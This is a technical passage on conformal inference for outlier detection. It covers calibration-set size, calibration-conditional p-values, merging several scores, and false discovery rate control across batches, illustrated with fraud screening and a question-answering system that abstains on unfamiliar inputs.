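Sometimes a developer has labelled outliers, such as a bank's records of confirmed fraud. The simplest way to use them is to train a binary classifier on ordinary and fraudulent transactions, then rank its score for a new transaction against its scores for held-out ordinary ones. Liang and colleagues confirm that this is valid, but point out that a one-class model, which learns only what ordinary cases look like, can detect more outliers when labelled outliers are scarce and the data have many dimensions.

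Their integrative p-value draws on both sources. It starts from two ordinary conformal p-values. The first, $u_0$, ranks the new case among ordinary cases and is small if the case looks unlike them. The other, $u_1$, ranks it among labelled outliers and is small if the case looks unlike those. The fused score is the ratio

$$r=\frac{u_0}{u_1},$$

and a small ratio is a reason to abstain. The ratio is not a p-value, because $u_0$ and $u_1$ come from the same case and depend on each other. The method therefore computes it for every ordinary calibration case as well, with the new case in the pool for $u_0$, and ranks the new ratio among them. The result is valid even if the labelled outliers are a biased or outdated collection, because only the ordinary cases have to be exchangeable.

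Labelled outliers also help choose between models. For each candidate, the method computes the median score of the labelled outliers and the median score of the calibration cases pooled with the new case. It keeps the model with the largest difference between the two medians. The pooled median does not depend on the order of the cases, so choosing a model this way preserves the guarantee.

The same comparison can show that a score points the wrong way. In one simulation with 1,000-dimensional data, every one-class model gave the outliers less extreme scores than the ordinary cases, so standard conformal p-values had no power. The integrative method reversed the sign and detected outliers. Perplexity had a milder form of this problem on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. With a few labelled articles from other publishers, the developer could have learned that low perplexity was the warning sign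 there.

Whether the ratio improves on $u_0$ alone depends on how clearly ordinary cases differ from the labelled outliers. For large batches, Liang and colleagues derive a rough condition: the average of $u_1$ among ordinary cases should be at most $1/\ln(n_1+1)$, where $n_1$ is the number of labelled outliers. With 100 outliers, this is about 0.22. A developer can estimate the average from data before deciding whether to use the method.

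The ratio can also make new kinds of outlier harder to detect. Suppose two transactions both have $u_0=0.02$. One resembles past fraud and has $u_1=0.80$, so its ratio is 0.025. The other is fraud unlike any on record, with $u_1=0.01$ and a ratio of 2. The method is much less likely to flag the second transaction, although both look equally unusual compared with ordinary transactions.

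## How large must the calibration set be?

The guarantees for conformal p-values hold on average over calibration sets, but a team usually collects one set and uses it for every decision. If that set contains too few unusual questions, its scores are too low. Later questions then look more unusual and all get smaller p-values, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. Using the set for more questions does not average out this error. If the true false-rejection rate for the team's set is 8% instead of 5%, the system declines about 800 of every 10,000 ordinary questions instead of 500 for as long as the team uses the set.

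A marginal guarantee bounds the average rate over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. A calibration-conditional guarantee bounds the rate for the set in use, with a stated confidence such as 90%. The confidence can't reach 100%, because any random sample may be unrepresentative.

### The realised rate for one calibration set

For a single score with a continuous distribution, the realised false-rejection rate follows a Beta distribution, a result that Bates and colleagues take from Vovk. The derivation assumes that the calibration cases are independent, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

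1. Let $a$ be $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down, and suppose it is at least 1. The p-value is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the new score exceeds the $a$-th largest calibration score.
2. For each calibration score $s_i$, let $T_i$ be the probability that a new ordinary case scores higher. The $T_i$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest scores have the smallest $T_i$.
3. For a given calibration set, the system therefore rejects an ordinary case with probability $R=T_{(a)}$, the $a$-th smallest of the $n$ uniform numbers.
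4. $R$ is at most $x$ exactly when at least $a$ of the uniform numbers are at most $x$, so
$$\mathbb{P}(R\le x)=\sum_{k=a}^{n}\binom{n}{k}x^k(1-x)^{n-k}.$$
This is the distribution function of $\text{Beta}(a,\,n+1-a)$, which has mean $\mu=a/(n+1)$ and variance $\mu(1-\mu)/(n+2)$.

At a level of 5%, three sizes of calibration set compare as follows.

| | 99 cases | 999 cases | 9,999 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
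| Distribution of the realised rate | Beta(5, 95) | Beta(50, 950) | Beta(500, 9,500) |
| Standard deviation, percentage points | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Middle 90% of calibration sets | 2.0% to 9.0% | 3.9% to 6.2% | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| Share of sets with a rate above 7.5% | 13% | under 0.1% | practically none |
| Threshold that keeps the rate to 5% with 90% confidence | 2.0% | 4.1% | 4.7% |

The average rate is 5% in every column, but nearly half of all calibration sets give a higher rate. The simplest remedy is a lower threshold, shown in the last row. With fewer than 45 calibration questions, no threshold can keep the chance of a rate above 5% to one in ten or less, even if the system abstains only when a question scores above every calibration question.

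Stricter levels need more calibration cases because, as Bates and colleagues note, the spread of the rate relative to its mean is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. A 1% level therefore needs five times as many cases as a 5% level for the same relative precision. With 1,600 cases at the 1% level, about one calibration set in thirty still gives a rate above 1.5%.

Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, calculate how much of this variation remains as the system handles more cases. When $\alpha(n+1)$ is a whole number, the share of $m$ new ordinary cases that the system rejects has variance

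$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[\frac1m+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\frac{1}{n+2}\right].$$

As $m$ grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches the variance of the Beta distribution. Only a larger calibration set reduces it.

Even with a larger calibration set, a test can exceed its intended false-rejection rate by chance when a test with a smaller set does not. In a simulation with normally distributed scores, Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, drew one calibration set of 50 cases and one of 500, then used each to test 200,000 ordinary cases at a 5% level. The test rejected 3.5% of these cases with the smaller set and 5.7% with the larger one. The average rates for sets of these sizes are 3.9% and 5.0%, so the larger set's rate was above average, but by less than one standard deviation. With that set, the test also detected 46.5% of unusual cases,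 compared with 44.1% for a test that used the true distribution of ordinary scores. The higher detection rate came from the higher false-rejection rate, so a team that looked only at detection would have wrongly concluded that the test was better.

### Calibration-conditional p-values

Lowering the threshold works if the developer fixes one threshold in advance. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that are valid at every threshold at once for the calibration set in use. With $D$ for the calibration set and $\tilde p$ for the adjusted p-value of an ordinary case, they require

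$$\mathbb{P}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}(\tilde p\le t\mid D)\le t\ \text{ for all } t\in(0,1)\Big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The inner probability is over new cases, and the outer one is over calibration sets. If $\delta=0.1$ and each team has its own calibration set, nine out of ten teams get p-values that are valid for their set.

The adjustment replaces each possible p-value $i/(n+1)$ with a larger number $b_i$ and leaves a p-value of 1 unchanged. The numbers $b_1\le\dots\le b_n$ must satisfy

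$$\mathbb{P}\big(T_{(1)}\le b_1,\ \dots,\ T_{(n)}\le b_n\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where the $T_{(i)}$ are again sorted uniform numbers. To see why this is enough, take any threshold $t$ and let $i$ be the largest index with $b_i\le t$. The adjusted p-value is at most $t$ exactly when the original one is at most $i/(n+1)$, which happens with probability $T_{(i)}$ for the set in use. Whenever all the inequalities hold, $T_{(i)}\le b_i\le t$.

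Many sequences meet the condition, and they differ in where they are tight. For abstention, the small p-values matter most. With 1,000 calibration cases and $\delta=0.1$, a sequence based on a generalised Simes inequality raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, and raises 0.025 to 0.038. A sequence based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound on the error of an empirical distribution, adds 0.039 to every value. By the formula in Bates and colleagues, this raises 0.001 to 0.040, although their text says the result exceeds 0.1. A third sequence, valid only in the limit of large calibration sets, gives about 0.004 for the smallest p-value and is tighter than the Simes version for moderately small ones when $n$ is large.

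Adjusting the p-values reduces detection power by lowering the effective threshold. With 1,000 calibration cases, a 5% test on Simes-adjusted p-values makes the same decisions as an ordinary test at 3.3%. With the usual settings, this effective threshold never rises above about 3.6%, however large the calibration set. The large-sample version also gives 3.3% with 1,000 cases, but it gives 4.4% with 10,000 and approaches 5% as the set grows. Bates and colleagues therefore combine the two, taking the smaller adjustment at each point and using simulation to restore the overall confidence.

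That method needs enough simulations to be accurate. Song and colleagues describe a version that is valid for any number of simulations. It counts the actual data set as an extra simulation, much as the 1 added in a conformal p-value counts the new case. In their comparison with 1,000 calibration cases, it was tighter than the Simes version over a broad range and similar to the combined method.

Validity at a single threshold fixed in advance requires a smaller correction than validity at all thresholds. The tenancy question had a recalibrated p-value of 0.04 from 999 calibration questions. This is below the fixed threshold of 0.041, which keeps the false-rejection rate to 5% with 90% confidence, so the system abstains. The Simes adjustment, which is valid at all thresholds, raises the p-value to about 0.059. This is above 0.05, so the system answers. A developer who has settled on one fused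 score and one level doesn't need validity at all thresholds.

Adjusting the p-values can greatly reduce power when the signal is weak. Bates and colleagues compared ordinary and adjusted p-values on several outlier-detection data sets, screening many cases at once with the false discovery rate limited to 20%. With the adjustment, power stayed at 98% on the Shuttle data but fell from 68% to 61% on credit-card fraud, and from 42% to 10% on a data set of digits with about 1,100 calibration cases.

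### Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 of Magesh and colleagues

A developer could adjust each of $K$ scores with $\delta/K$ in place of $\delta$, then merge the adjusted p-values with any rule that is valid under arbitrary dependence. Magesh and colleagues, whose work appeared in a journal as *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing* (2023), adjust the thresholds instead, and only at the $K$ levels that their Algorithm 1 uses. The algorithm abstains if, for some $j$, the $j$-th smallest conformal p-value is at most

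$$\alpha_j=\frac{\alpha j}{(1+\epsilon)K\ell_K}.$$

These are the thresholds of Hommel's rule, with its factor $\ell_K=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K$, divided by $1+\epsilon$ to leave room for an unlucky calibration set.

Let $r_{ij}$ be the realised rate at which score $i$ gives ordinary cases a p-value of at most $\alpha_j$. It follows a Beta distribution with parameters $a_j$ and $n+1-a_j$, where $a_j$ is $(n+1)\alpha_j$ rounded down. With $\mu_j=a_j/(n+1)$ for its mean and $I_x(a,b)$ for the distribution function of $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ at $x$, Lemma 1 requires

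$$\min_{j=1,\dots,K} I_{(1+\epsilon)\mu_j}(a_j,\,n+1-a_j)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\delta}{K^2}.$$

In words, each realised rate may exceed $1+\epsilon$ times its average with probability at most $\delta/K^2$. There are $K^2$ rates, one for each pair of score and threshold, so, as in the proof for Bonferroni, the probability that any of them exceeds its limit is at most $K^2\cdot\delta/K^2=\delta$. With confidence $1-\delta$, every $r_{ij}$ is therefore at most $(1+\epsilon)\alpha_j=\alpha j/(K\ell_K)$.

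By Theorem 1, the false-rejection rate for the calibration set in use is then at most $\alpha$, no matter how the scores depend on each other. The proof resembles the staircase argument for Hommel's rule, but it holds the calibration set fixed.

1. Give a p-value the weight $1/j$ if it lies above $\alpha_{j-1}$ and at or below $\alpha_j$, with $\alpha_0=0$, and no weight if it is above $\alpha_K$. By the same counting as for Hommel's rule, the total weight is at least 1 whenever the algorithm abstains.
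2. By Markov's inequality, the probability of abstaining on an ordinary case is at most the expected total weight,
$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{r_{ij}-r_{i,j-1}}{j},\qquad r_{i0}=0.$$
3. Collecting the terms for each $r_{ij}$ turns this into
$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{r_{ij}}{j(j+1)}+\frac{r_{iK}}{K}\right].$$
4. Replacing each $r_{ij}$ with its upper limit $\alpha j/(K\ell_K)$ gives
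$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha}{K\ell_K}\left[\frac12+\dots+\frac1K+1\right]=\alpha.$$

Magesh and colleagues derive the inequality in step 2 with a longer argument, which splits the event according to how many p-values are low. They also measured false-rejection rates for two image data sets and two networks. The rate stayed within the bound in every setting, well below it for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and close to it for ResNet on SVHN.

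### Resolution with eleven scores

Each additional score lowers the first threshold of Algorithm 1, and a conformal p-value can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. With eleven scores, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=1$, the first threshold is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{0.1}{2\times 11\times 3.02}\approx 0.0015.$$

With fewer than 664 calibration cases, no p-value can be this small, so a single score can never trigger abstention, however extreme it is, but several together still can. With 500 cases, the system abstains if two scores exceed their values on every calibration case. With 99 cases, seven of the eleven scores must do so, even though the rule is meant to catch a single strong warning.

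Random smoothing removes the lower limit on the p-value by replacing the added one in the numerator with a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The marginal guarantee still holds. In Deng and Fu's simulation with 50 calibration cases, smoothing raised detection at the 5% level from 37% to 42%. With 500 cases it made almost no difference, and the false-rejection rate stayed at 5.7%, because smoothing does not correct an unlucky calibration set. Smoothing also makes decisions partly random. For example, with eleven scores and 332 calibration cases, the rule would abstain about half the time on an input that is extreme on only one score.

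Lemma 1 also needs far more calibration cases than it takes to reach the first threshold. Magesh and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images. With eleven scores, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=1$, about seven of those images determine the first threshold for each score, and the realised rate at that threshold has a 1.4% chance of exceeding twice its average. The lemma requires this chance to be at most $\delta/121$, which is below 0.9% for any $\delta$ less than 1, so the condition fails at every confidence level.

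The lemma is stricter than the theorem requires, however. It treats all 121 events as if they were as likely to fail as the worst one, and it rounds the thresholds down to the nearest possible p-value. The actual probabilities that $r_{ij}$ exceeds $(1+\epsilon)\alpha_j$ add up to about 0.09, so the same 5,000 images do support the guarantee, with 91% confidence.

### Four scores and 1,000 prompts

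Li and colleagues apply the same algorithm to language models with four scores, $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 calibration prompts. They note that the required calibration set size depends only on $\alpha$, $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and $K$, not on the model or the data.

- The thresholds are $0.006j$, so $a_1$ is $1{,}001\times0.006$ rounded down, which is 6.
- The average rate at the first threshold is $6/1{,}001$, and the realised rate exceeds twice that with probability 0.0200. The other three thresholds have lower failure probabilities.
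- The lemma therefore requires $\delta/16\ge0.0200$, or $\delta\ge0.32$.

This means 68% confidence, so the lemma allows almost one calibration set in three to violate the bound. Adding up the 16 actual failure probabilities again gives a much lower total, about 0.09, which means 91% confidence.

Li and colleagues say that 1,000 prompts are too few for a strong theoretical guarantee. In their experiments, they instead choose the thresholds' coefficient empirically so that the false-rejection rate is 10%. This is a fair way to compare detection power between methods, but Theorem 1 does not apply to thresholds chosen this way.

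They also tried 3,000 calibration prompts, for which the lemma with $\epsilon=1$ would give more than 99% confidence. To get that many, they pooled prompts from two question-answering data sets, CoQA and TriviaQA. Pooling also changes the null hypothesis, so the bound applies to prompts drawn from the mixture. The rate could be above 10% on one data set if it is below 10% on the other.

### Bonferroni and a single recalibrated score

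The Bonferroni version of the test needs fewer calibration cases. It abstains if any p-value is at most $\alpha/((1+\epsilon)K)$, a threshold $\ell_K$ times as high as the first one in Algorithm 1. Each score has only one threshold, so $K$ events can fail instead of $K^2$, and Theorem 2 of Magesh and colleagues requires $1-\delta/K$ instead of $1-\delta/K^2$. A recalibrated fusion rule has one score and one threshold, so the number of cases it needs does not depend on how many signals it combines.

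The table gives the smallest calibration sets for $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=1$. The confidence columns use the conditions of Magesh and colleagues with $\delta=0.1$.

| Rule | 4 scores: one score can trigger abstention | 4 scores: 90% confidence | 11 scores: one score can trigger abstention | 11 scores: 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 166 | 1,666 | 664 | 10,629 |
| Bonferroni | 79 | 479 | 219 | 1,979 |
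| One recalibrated score | 19 | 39 | 19 | 39 |

With the recalibrated score, the fused score itself triggers abstention, and the fusion rule determines whether one extreme signal can raise it high enough.

These sizes are small because $\epsilon=1$ halves every threshold, which reduces detection power. With $\epsilon=0.1$, which lowers each threshold by only about a tenth, one recalibrated score needs about 1,700 cases for 90% confidence. By the condition in Lemma 1, Algorithm 1 with eleven scores needs about 380,000. The requirement grows so fast because precision depends on how many calibration cases lie beyond the threshold, and at $\alpha_1$ fewer than three in every thousand do.

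With four scores and a fixed budget of 1,000 prompts, the methods also differ in how far their thresholds fall below the values they could use with unlimited data. For a 10% limit with about 90% confidence, the threshold for a recalibrated score falls from 10% to 8.8%, the Bonferroni threshold for each score falls from 2.5% to 1.6%, and the first threshold of Algorithm 1 falls from 1.2% to 0.6%.

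The recalibration figures assume that the developer fixed the fusion rule without using the 1,000 prompts. If the rule merges conformal p-values and half the prompts are set aside as its reference cases, 500 remain for the final ranking, and the threshold falls only from 10% to about 8%. Ranking all the calibration prompts and the new case in one pool avoids the split, but the calibration prompts' fused scores then change with each new case, so the Beta distribution no longer describes the realised rate exactly.

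## What changes when many inputs are screened together?

When a batch of $m$ inputs is screened with $K$ scores, the p-values form a table with one row for each input and one column for each score. Merging combines the $K$ p-values in a row to test a single hypothesis, that the input is ordinary. Screening the batch with one score uses the $m$ p-values in a column to test $m$ hypotheses, some true and some false.

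The p-values in a row depend on each other because all the scores describe the same input. The inputs in a column may be unrelated, but the system ranks them all against the same calibration set, so an unrepresentative calibration set shifts all their p-values in the same direction.

### Fisher's rule across a batch

Bates and colleagues calculate the strength of this dependence. For a score without ties, the p-values of any two ordinary inputs have a correlation of exactly $1/(n+2)$, and their logarithms have the same correlation. With 999 calibration questions, that is about 0.001. Even this small correlation can matter because it affects every pair in the batch, and 1,000 questions form almost 500,000 pairs.

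Suppose a developer wants to know whether a batch contains any unfamiliar questions at all, and applies Fisher's rule to the column. With independent p-values, the statistic $T=-2\sum_j\ln p_j$ would have a variance of $4m$. The shared calibration set raises it to about

$$4m\left(1+\frac{m-1}{n+2}\right).$$

With $\gamma$ test inputs for every calibration case, the variance is therefore about $1+\gamma$ times as large as Fisher's rule assumes. Bates and colleagues prove that for large $n$ the false-alarm rate approaches

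$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the upper tail probability of the standard normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the point that it exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For a 5% test, this point is 1.645. With three times as many test inputs as calibration cases, the formula halves it to 0.82, and the test rejects 20.5% of entirely ordinary batches. With equal numbers, it rejects 12.2%. These rates are averages over calibration sets. At three test inputs per calibration case, one calibration set in ten gives a rate above 71.7%.

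Bates and colleagues also give a correction that divides the deviation of $T$ from its mean of $2m$ by $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$. Dividing $T$ itself would also shrink the mean and make the test far too cautious. Even the corrected test shows only that a batch contains something unfamiliar, not which questions to refuse.

### Positive regression dependence and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure picks out individual inputs. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which

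$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{\alpha k}{m},$$

and rejects the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Its target is the false discovery rate, the expected share of ordinary inputs among those it rejects, which counts as zero when it rejects none. At a threshold of $t$, chance alone puts at most about $mt$ ordinary inputs below the threshold. If $k$ inputs lie below it, the share of false rejections should be at most about $mt/k$, and the procedure keeps this estimate at or below $\alpha$.

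For this reasoning to give a guarantee, the p-values must be independent or satisfy a condition such as positive regression dependence, the tendency to rise together that the Simes rule also relies on. The formal definition uses increasing sets. A set of p-value lists is increasing if raising any values in a list never takes the list out of the set. For example, the lists for which the procedure rejects fewer than ten inputs form an increasing set. Positive regression dependence means that for every ordinary input $i$ and every increasing set $A$, the probability $\mathbb{P}(\text{list}\in A\mid p_i=x)$ never falls as $x$ rises.

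Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have this property when the ordinary inputs are independent of each other and of the calibration data.

1. Put the calibration scores and the score of ordinary question $i$ in one pool. Question $i$ is equally likely to hold any rank in the pool, whatever the values are.
2. The system ranks every other question against the scores that remain when question $i$ leaves the pool.
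3. A higher $p_i$ means that question $i$ took a lower score with it. The remaining scores are then higher, so every other p-value rises or stays the same.

The property is enough for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Let $R$ be the number of rejections and $t_k=\alpha k/m$. Ordinary input $i$ adds to the false discovery rate

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac1k\,\mathbb{P}(p_i\le t_k,\,R=k)\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbb{P}(R=k\mid p_i\le t_k),$$

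because $p_i\le t_k$ has probability at most $\alpha k/m$. Each term on the right equals $\mathbb{P}(R\le k\mid p_i\le t_k)-\mathbb{P}(R\le k-1\mid p_i\le t_k)$. Higher p-values lead to fewer rejections, so under positive regression dependence the subtracted probability is at least $\mathbb{P}(R\le k-1\mid p_i\le t_{k-1})$. Successive terms then cancel, and the sum is at most 1. Each ordinary input therefore adds at most $\alpha/m$, and the false discovery rate is at most $\pi_0\alpha$, where $\pi_0$ is the share of ordinary inputs in the batch.

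The pool argument assumes that the rank of question $i$ carries no information about the other scores. This is reasonable for separate questions but not for several scores of one question, which is why Magesh and colleagues say that the result does not apply in their setting. The false discovery rate also has no separate meaning within a row, because when a question is ordinary, all $K$ hypotheses are true and any rejection is false, so the false discovery rate equals the false-rejection rate.

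Reweighting the calibration cases to match a different mix of inputs can also break positive dependence. In *Almost Controlled*, Lim (2026) constructs a case with 80 calibration points, 8 test inputs and extreme weights in which the procedure has a false discovery rate of 11.4% at a 10% target. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version would still be valid, because it divides $\alpha$ by the factor $\ell_m$ from Hommel's rule. For 1,000 questions the divisor is 7.49, so a 10% target becomes 1.3%. With 999 calibration questions, this version would refuse either no questions or at least 75.

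### A batch of 1,000 questions

Suppose 50 questions in a batch of 1,000 are unfamiliar. A rule with a fixed false-rejection rate of 5% refuses about 48 of the 950 familiar ones, however well the score works. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, that number depends on how well the score works. The table assumes that familiar questions' scores follow a standard normal distribution, that unfamiliar questions' scores are 3 points higher on average with the same spread, and that the calibration set is very large.

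| Expected numbers | Fixed 5% false-rejection rate | Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions refused | 48 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar questions refused | 46 | 31 |
| Unfamiliar questions answered | 4 | 19 |
| Familiar share of all refusals | 51% | 9.5% |

If a specialist has to review every refusal, the fixed rate wastes half of the specialist's time, so controlling the false discovery rate suits such cases better. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank that investigates flagged transactions and may have to contact the customer. For the questions here, however, controlling the false discovery rate lets through almost five times as many unfamiliar ones as the fixed rate does. The fixed rate therefore suits a system for which answering an unfamiliar question does more harm than refusing a familiar one. It also allows the system to decide on each question as it arrives.

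The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold depends on the batch. It is about 0.0034 in this example, but it would be about 0.048 if half the questions were unfamiliar. The tenancy question has a recalibrated p-value of 0.04, so the procedure refuses it only if it refuses at least 400 of the 1,000 questions. The decision about one user's question therefore depends on what other users asked.

Since no p-value is below $1/(n+1)$, Deng and Fu note that the procedure refuses either no inputs or at least $m/((n+1)\alpha)$, a minimum that grows as the calibration set shrinks. In this batch, the minimum is 10 refusals with 999 calibration questions and 100 with 99. As only 50 questions are unfamiliar, the smaller set would usually lead to no refusals. Random smoothing removes the minimum, and Deng and Fu prove that it preserves positive regression dependence, even with tied scores, if each input gets its own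 independent random draw. They also show that giving the more favourable draws to inputs with higher scores can push the false discovery rate above its target.

The procedure is also stricter than necessary when many inputs are unfamiliar, because it achieves $\pi_0\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$. Storey's correction estimates $\pi_0$ from the p-values above some cutoff $\lambda$, most of which should come from ordinary inputs:

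$$\hat\pi_0=\frac{1+\#\{j:p_j>\lambda\}}{m(1-\lambda)}.$$

The developer then runs the procedure at level $\alpha/\hat\pi_0$. Positive regression dependence alone does not guarantee that this controls the false discovery rate, but Bates and colleagues prove that it does for conformal p-values when $\lambda$ is a multiple of $1/(n+1)$.

The estimate is too high if some unfamiliar inputs look exceptionally normal, as the CNN and Daily Mail summaries tended to when scored by perplexity. To address this, Gao and Roquain (2026) count only the p-values in an interval chosen from the data and correct for that choice in *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection*. In a simulation where half of 1,000 inputs were outliers and some of these had very large p-values, their method rejected 112.6 inputs on average, compared with 99.7 for the standard procedure.

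### Merging within inputs, then testing across them

A system with several scores for each question in a batch can first merge each question's scores into one p-value, then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the merged p-values.

The simplest valid version fixes the fusion rule on separate data, then recalibrates the fused score. Each question then has a single score, so the theorem for one score applies, however strongly the original scores depend on each other. The familiar questions must be independent of each other and of the calibration set, or at least exchangeable with it as a group, given the scores of the unfamiliar ones.

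If the developer instead applies Bonferroni to each row and skips recalibration, each merged p-value is still valid on its own. But each now depends on $K$ columns of calibration scores, and the theorem of Bates and colleagues does not cover their joint behaviour. The developer could use Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter level or start from calibration-conditional p-values. The second option works because separate questions are independent given the calibration set, so their merged p-values are too, and the usual guarantee holds with the stated confidence. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) proves positive regression dependence for merged p-values, but each of those summarises many inputs from one data set under a single score.

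A merging rule that is invalid in the first stage is a bigger problem in a batch than in a single decision. Bergamin and colleagues use their Fisher p-values to control the false discovery rate across images. With two identical scores, Fisher's rule falsely rejects inputs at slightly less than twice the nominal rate when the level is 5%. At 0.0034, the threshold in the batch example, it would reject 1.96% of ordinary inputs, almost six times the nominal rate.

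With e-values, the system can average each question's e-values and then apply the e-BH procedure to the averages, which controls the false discovery rate under any dependence. For $m$ questions, e-BH rejects the $k$ with the largest e-values, using the largest $k$ at which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least $m/(\alpha k)$. However, converting each conformal p-value to an e-value with a calibrator gives the procedure too little power. With 999 calibration questions, the calibrator $1/(2\sqrt p)$ never gives more than 15.8, so in a batch of 1,000 with a 10% target the procedure would have to refuse at least 633 questions or none.

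Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, construct stronger ones from the whole batch. They run a Benjamini–Hochberg analysis at an inner level $\alpha_{\text{bh}}$ to find a score threshold. An input at or above the threshold gets the value

$$e=\frac{n+1}{1+\#\{\text{calibration scores at or above the threshold}\}},$$

and any other input gets zero. An individual value can average more than 1 for an ordinary input, but the expected total over the ordinary inputs is at most $m$, which is enough for e-BH. Bashari and colleagues average these values over several random splits of the data. The bound on the total holds for each analysis separately, so it also holds for an average over distance, perplexity and confidence with weights fixed in advance.

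With one score, *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) shows that matching conformal e-values lead to the same rejections as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, so using them loses nothing. With several scores, *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) points out that zeros from some analyses shrink the average e-value for all but the most extreme outliers. In the batch example, a question above the threshold has an e-value of about 294, which is just large enough for e-BH to refuse 34 questions. If only one of three scores flags a question, its average e-value is 98, and e-BH would have to refuse about 100 questions to include it. A stricter inner level flags fewer questions but gives each a larger e-value.

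### Fusion rules that learn from the batch

Huo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency*, work out when the batch can be used to build a fusion rule. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid if the same score function is applied to every input and is built without distinguishing calibration inputs from test inputs, as in AdaDetect. For example, a developer with some labelled unfamiliar questions can train a classifier to separate them from a pool of the calibration questions and the batch. All the ordinary questions can then be used for calibration, since none have to be set aside for training.

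The integrative p-values of Liang and colleagues do not meet this condition because the score function changes with the input under test. Each p-value is valid on its own, but using them together requires an extra step called conditional calibration. For each input, the system reruns the procedure with that input's p-value set to zero and the others recomputed from a pool that includes that input. The resulting number of rejections determines the input's threshold, and a random step removes some rejections if these numbers are inconsistent. In experiments by Huo and colleagues, conditional calibration gave results close to those of the plain procedure, but the proof covers only the version with conditional calibration.

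Conditional calibration also lets a developer choose among several fusion rules after seeing the batch. Keeping the rule that refuses the most questions can inflate the false discovery rate, so Huo and colleagues instead repeat the choice for each input. They count refusals in a way that treats the input and the calibration cases alike, which makes the choice part of the score.

Unfamiliar questions may also arrive in clusters, for instance from one customer or during one hour. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses this clustering by pairing each test question with a held-out ordinary one. Both members of a pair get the same weight, which is higher where unfamiliar questions seem common. The guarantee then requires only that swapping the members of a pair makes no difference when the test question is ordinary. A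 batch of 1,000 test questions needs 1,000 ordinary questions for the pairs, in addition to the calibration set.

### Conformal selection

Conformal selection reverses the null hypothesis, assuming that an answer fails some requirement, such as being correct. The system gives the answer when it rejects this hypothesis. The false discovery rate is then the expected share of wrong answers among those the system gives. Controlling the false-rejection rate would not control this share. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) describes the general method for any outcome that must exceed a threshold.

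When answers are either right or wrong, the developer can compute a p-value by ranking the model's confidence in a new answer against its confidence in wrong calibration answers. A small p-value means that few of those wrong answers had such high confidence. The wrong answers in the batch must be exchangeable with those in the calibration set, but the proportion of answers that are wrong may differ between the two. Huo and colleagues note that versions that calibrate on right and wrong answers together can be sensitive to a change in that proportion.

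Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers would be wrong, and confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with means two standard deviations apart. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 10% target, the system gives about 446 answers, of which 3% are wrong. The error rate is well below the target because $\pi_0$, which is now the share of wrong answers, is only 0.3. With Storey's correction at $\lambda=0.5$, the system gives about 676 answers, of which 9% are wrong. The correction would have changed little in the search for unfamiliar questions, where $\pi_0$ was 0.95.

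*Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (2025) extends the method to several requirements, so a developer could ask for answers that are both correct and complete. These requirements apply to the outcome, and the system can still use one fused score to judge whether an answer meets them.

### Error shares in a single batch

The false discovery rate is an average over batches and calibration sets, and the share of refusals that are false in a single batch can be very different. If a batch contains no unfamiliar questions, every refusal is false, so the share is either 0 or 100%. A 10% target allows one such batch in ten to have refusals. Repeated questions can also cause false refusals in groups. If a log of 1,000 questions contains 50 copies of one ordinary question with a p-value of 0.005, the procedure refuses all 50.

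Song and colleagues provide upper bounds on the share in the current batch. The joint distribution of the p-values of ordinary inputs depends only on ranks, so they can simulate it with uniform random numbers, whatever the data and the score. The resulting bounds hold at every threshold simultaneously with a chosen confidence, such as 90%. A developer can therefore look at the batch, choose a threshold that leaves the reviewers a manageable number of cases, and still have a valid bound.

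Zhu and Simeone also allow the developer to choose after seeing the data, for instance by asking for at least 600 answers. Their method reports an estimated error share $\hat\alpha$ for the selected answers and guarantees that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{actual error share}}{\hat\alpha}\right]\le 1.$$

A bound on the average error share across batches is weaker than a bound for the current batch. The average could be 10% even if half of all batches had an error share of 20% and the other half had no errors.

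## Which guarantees survive distribution shift?

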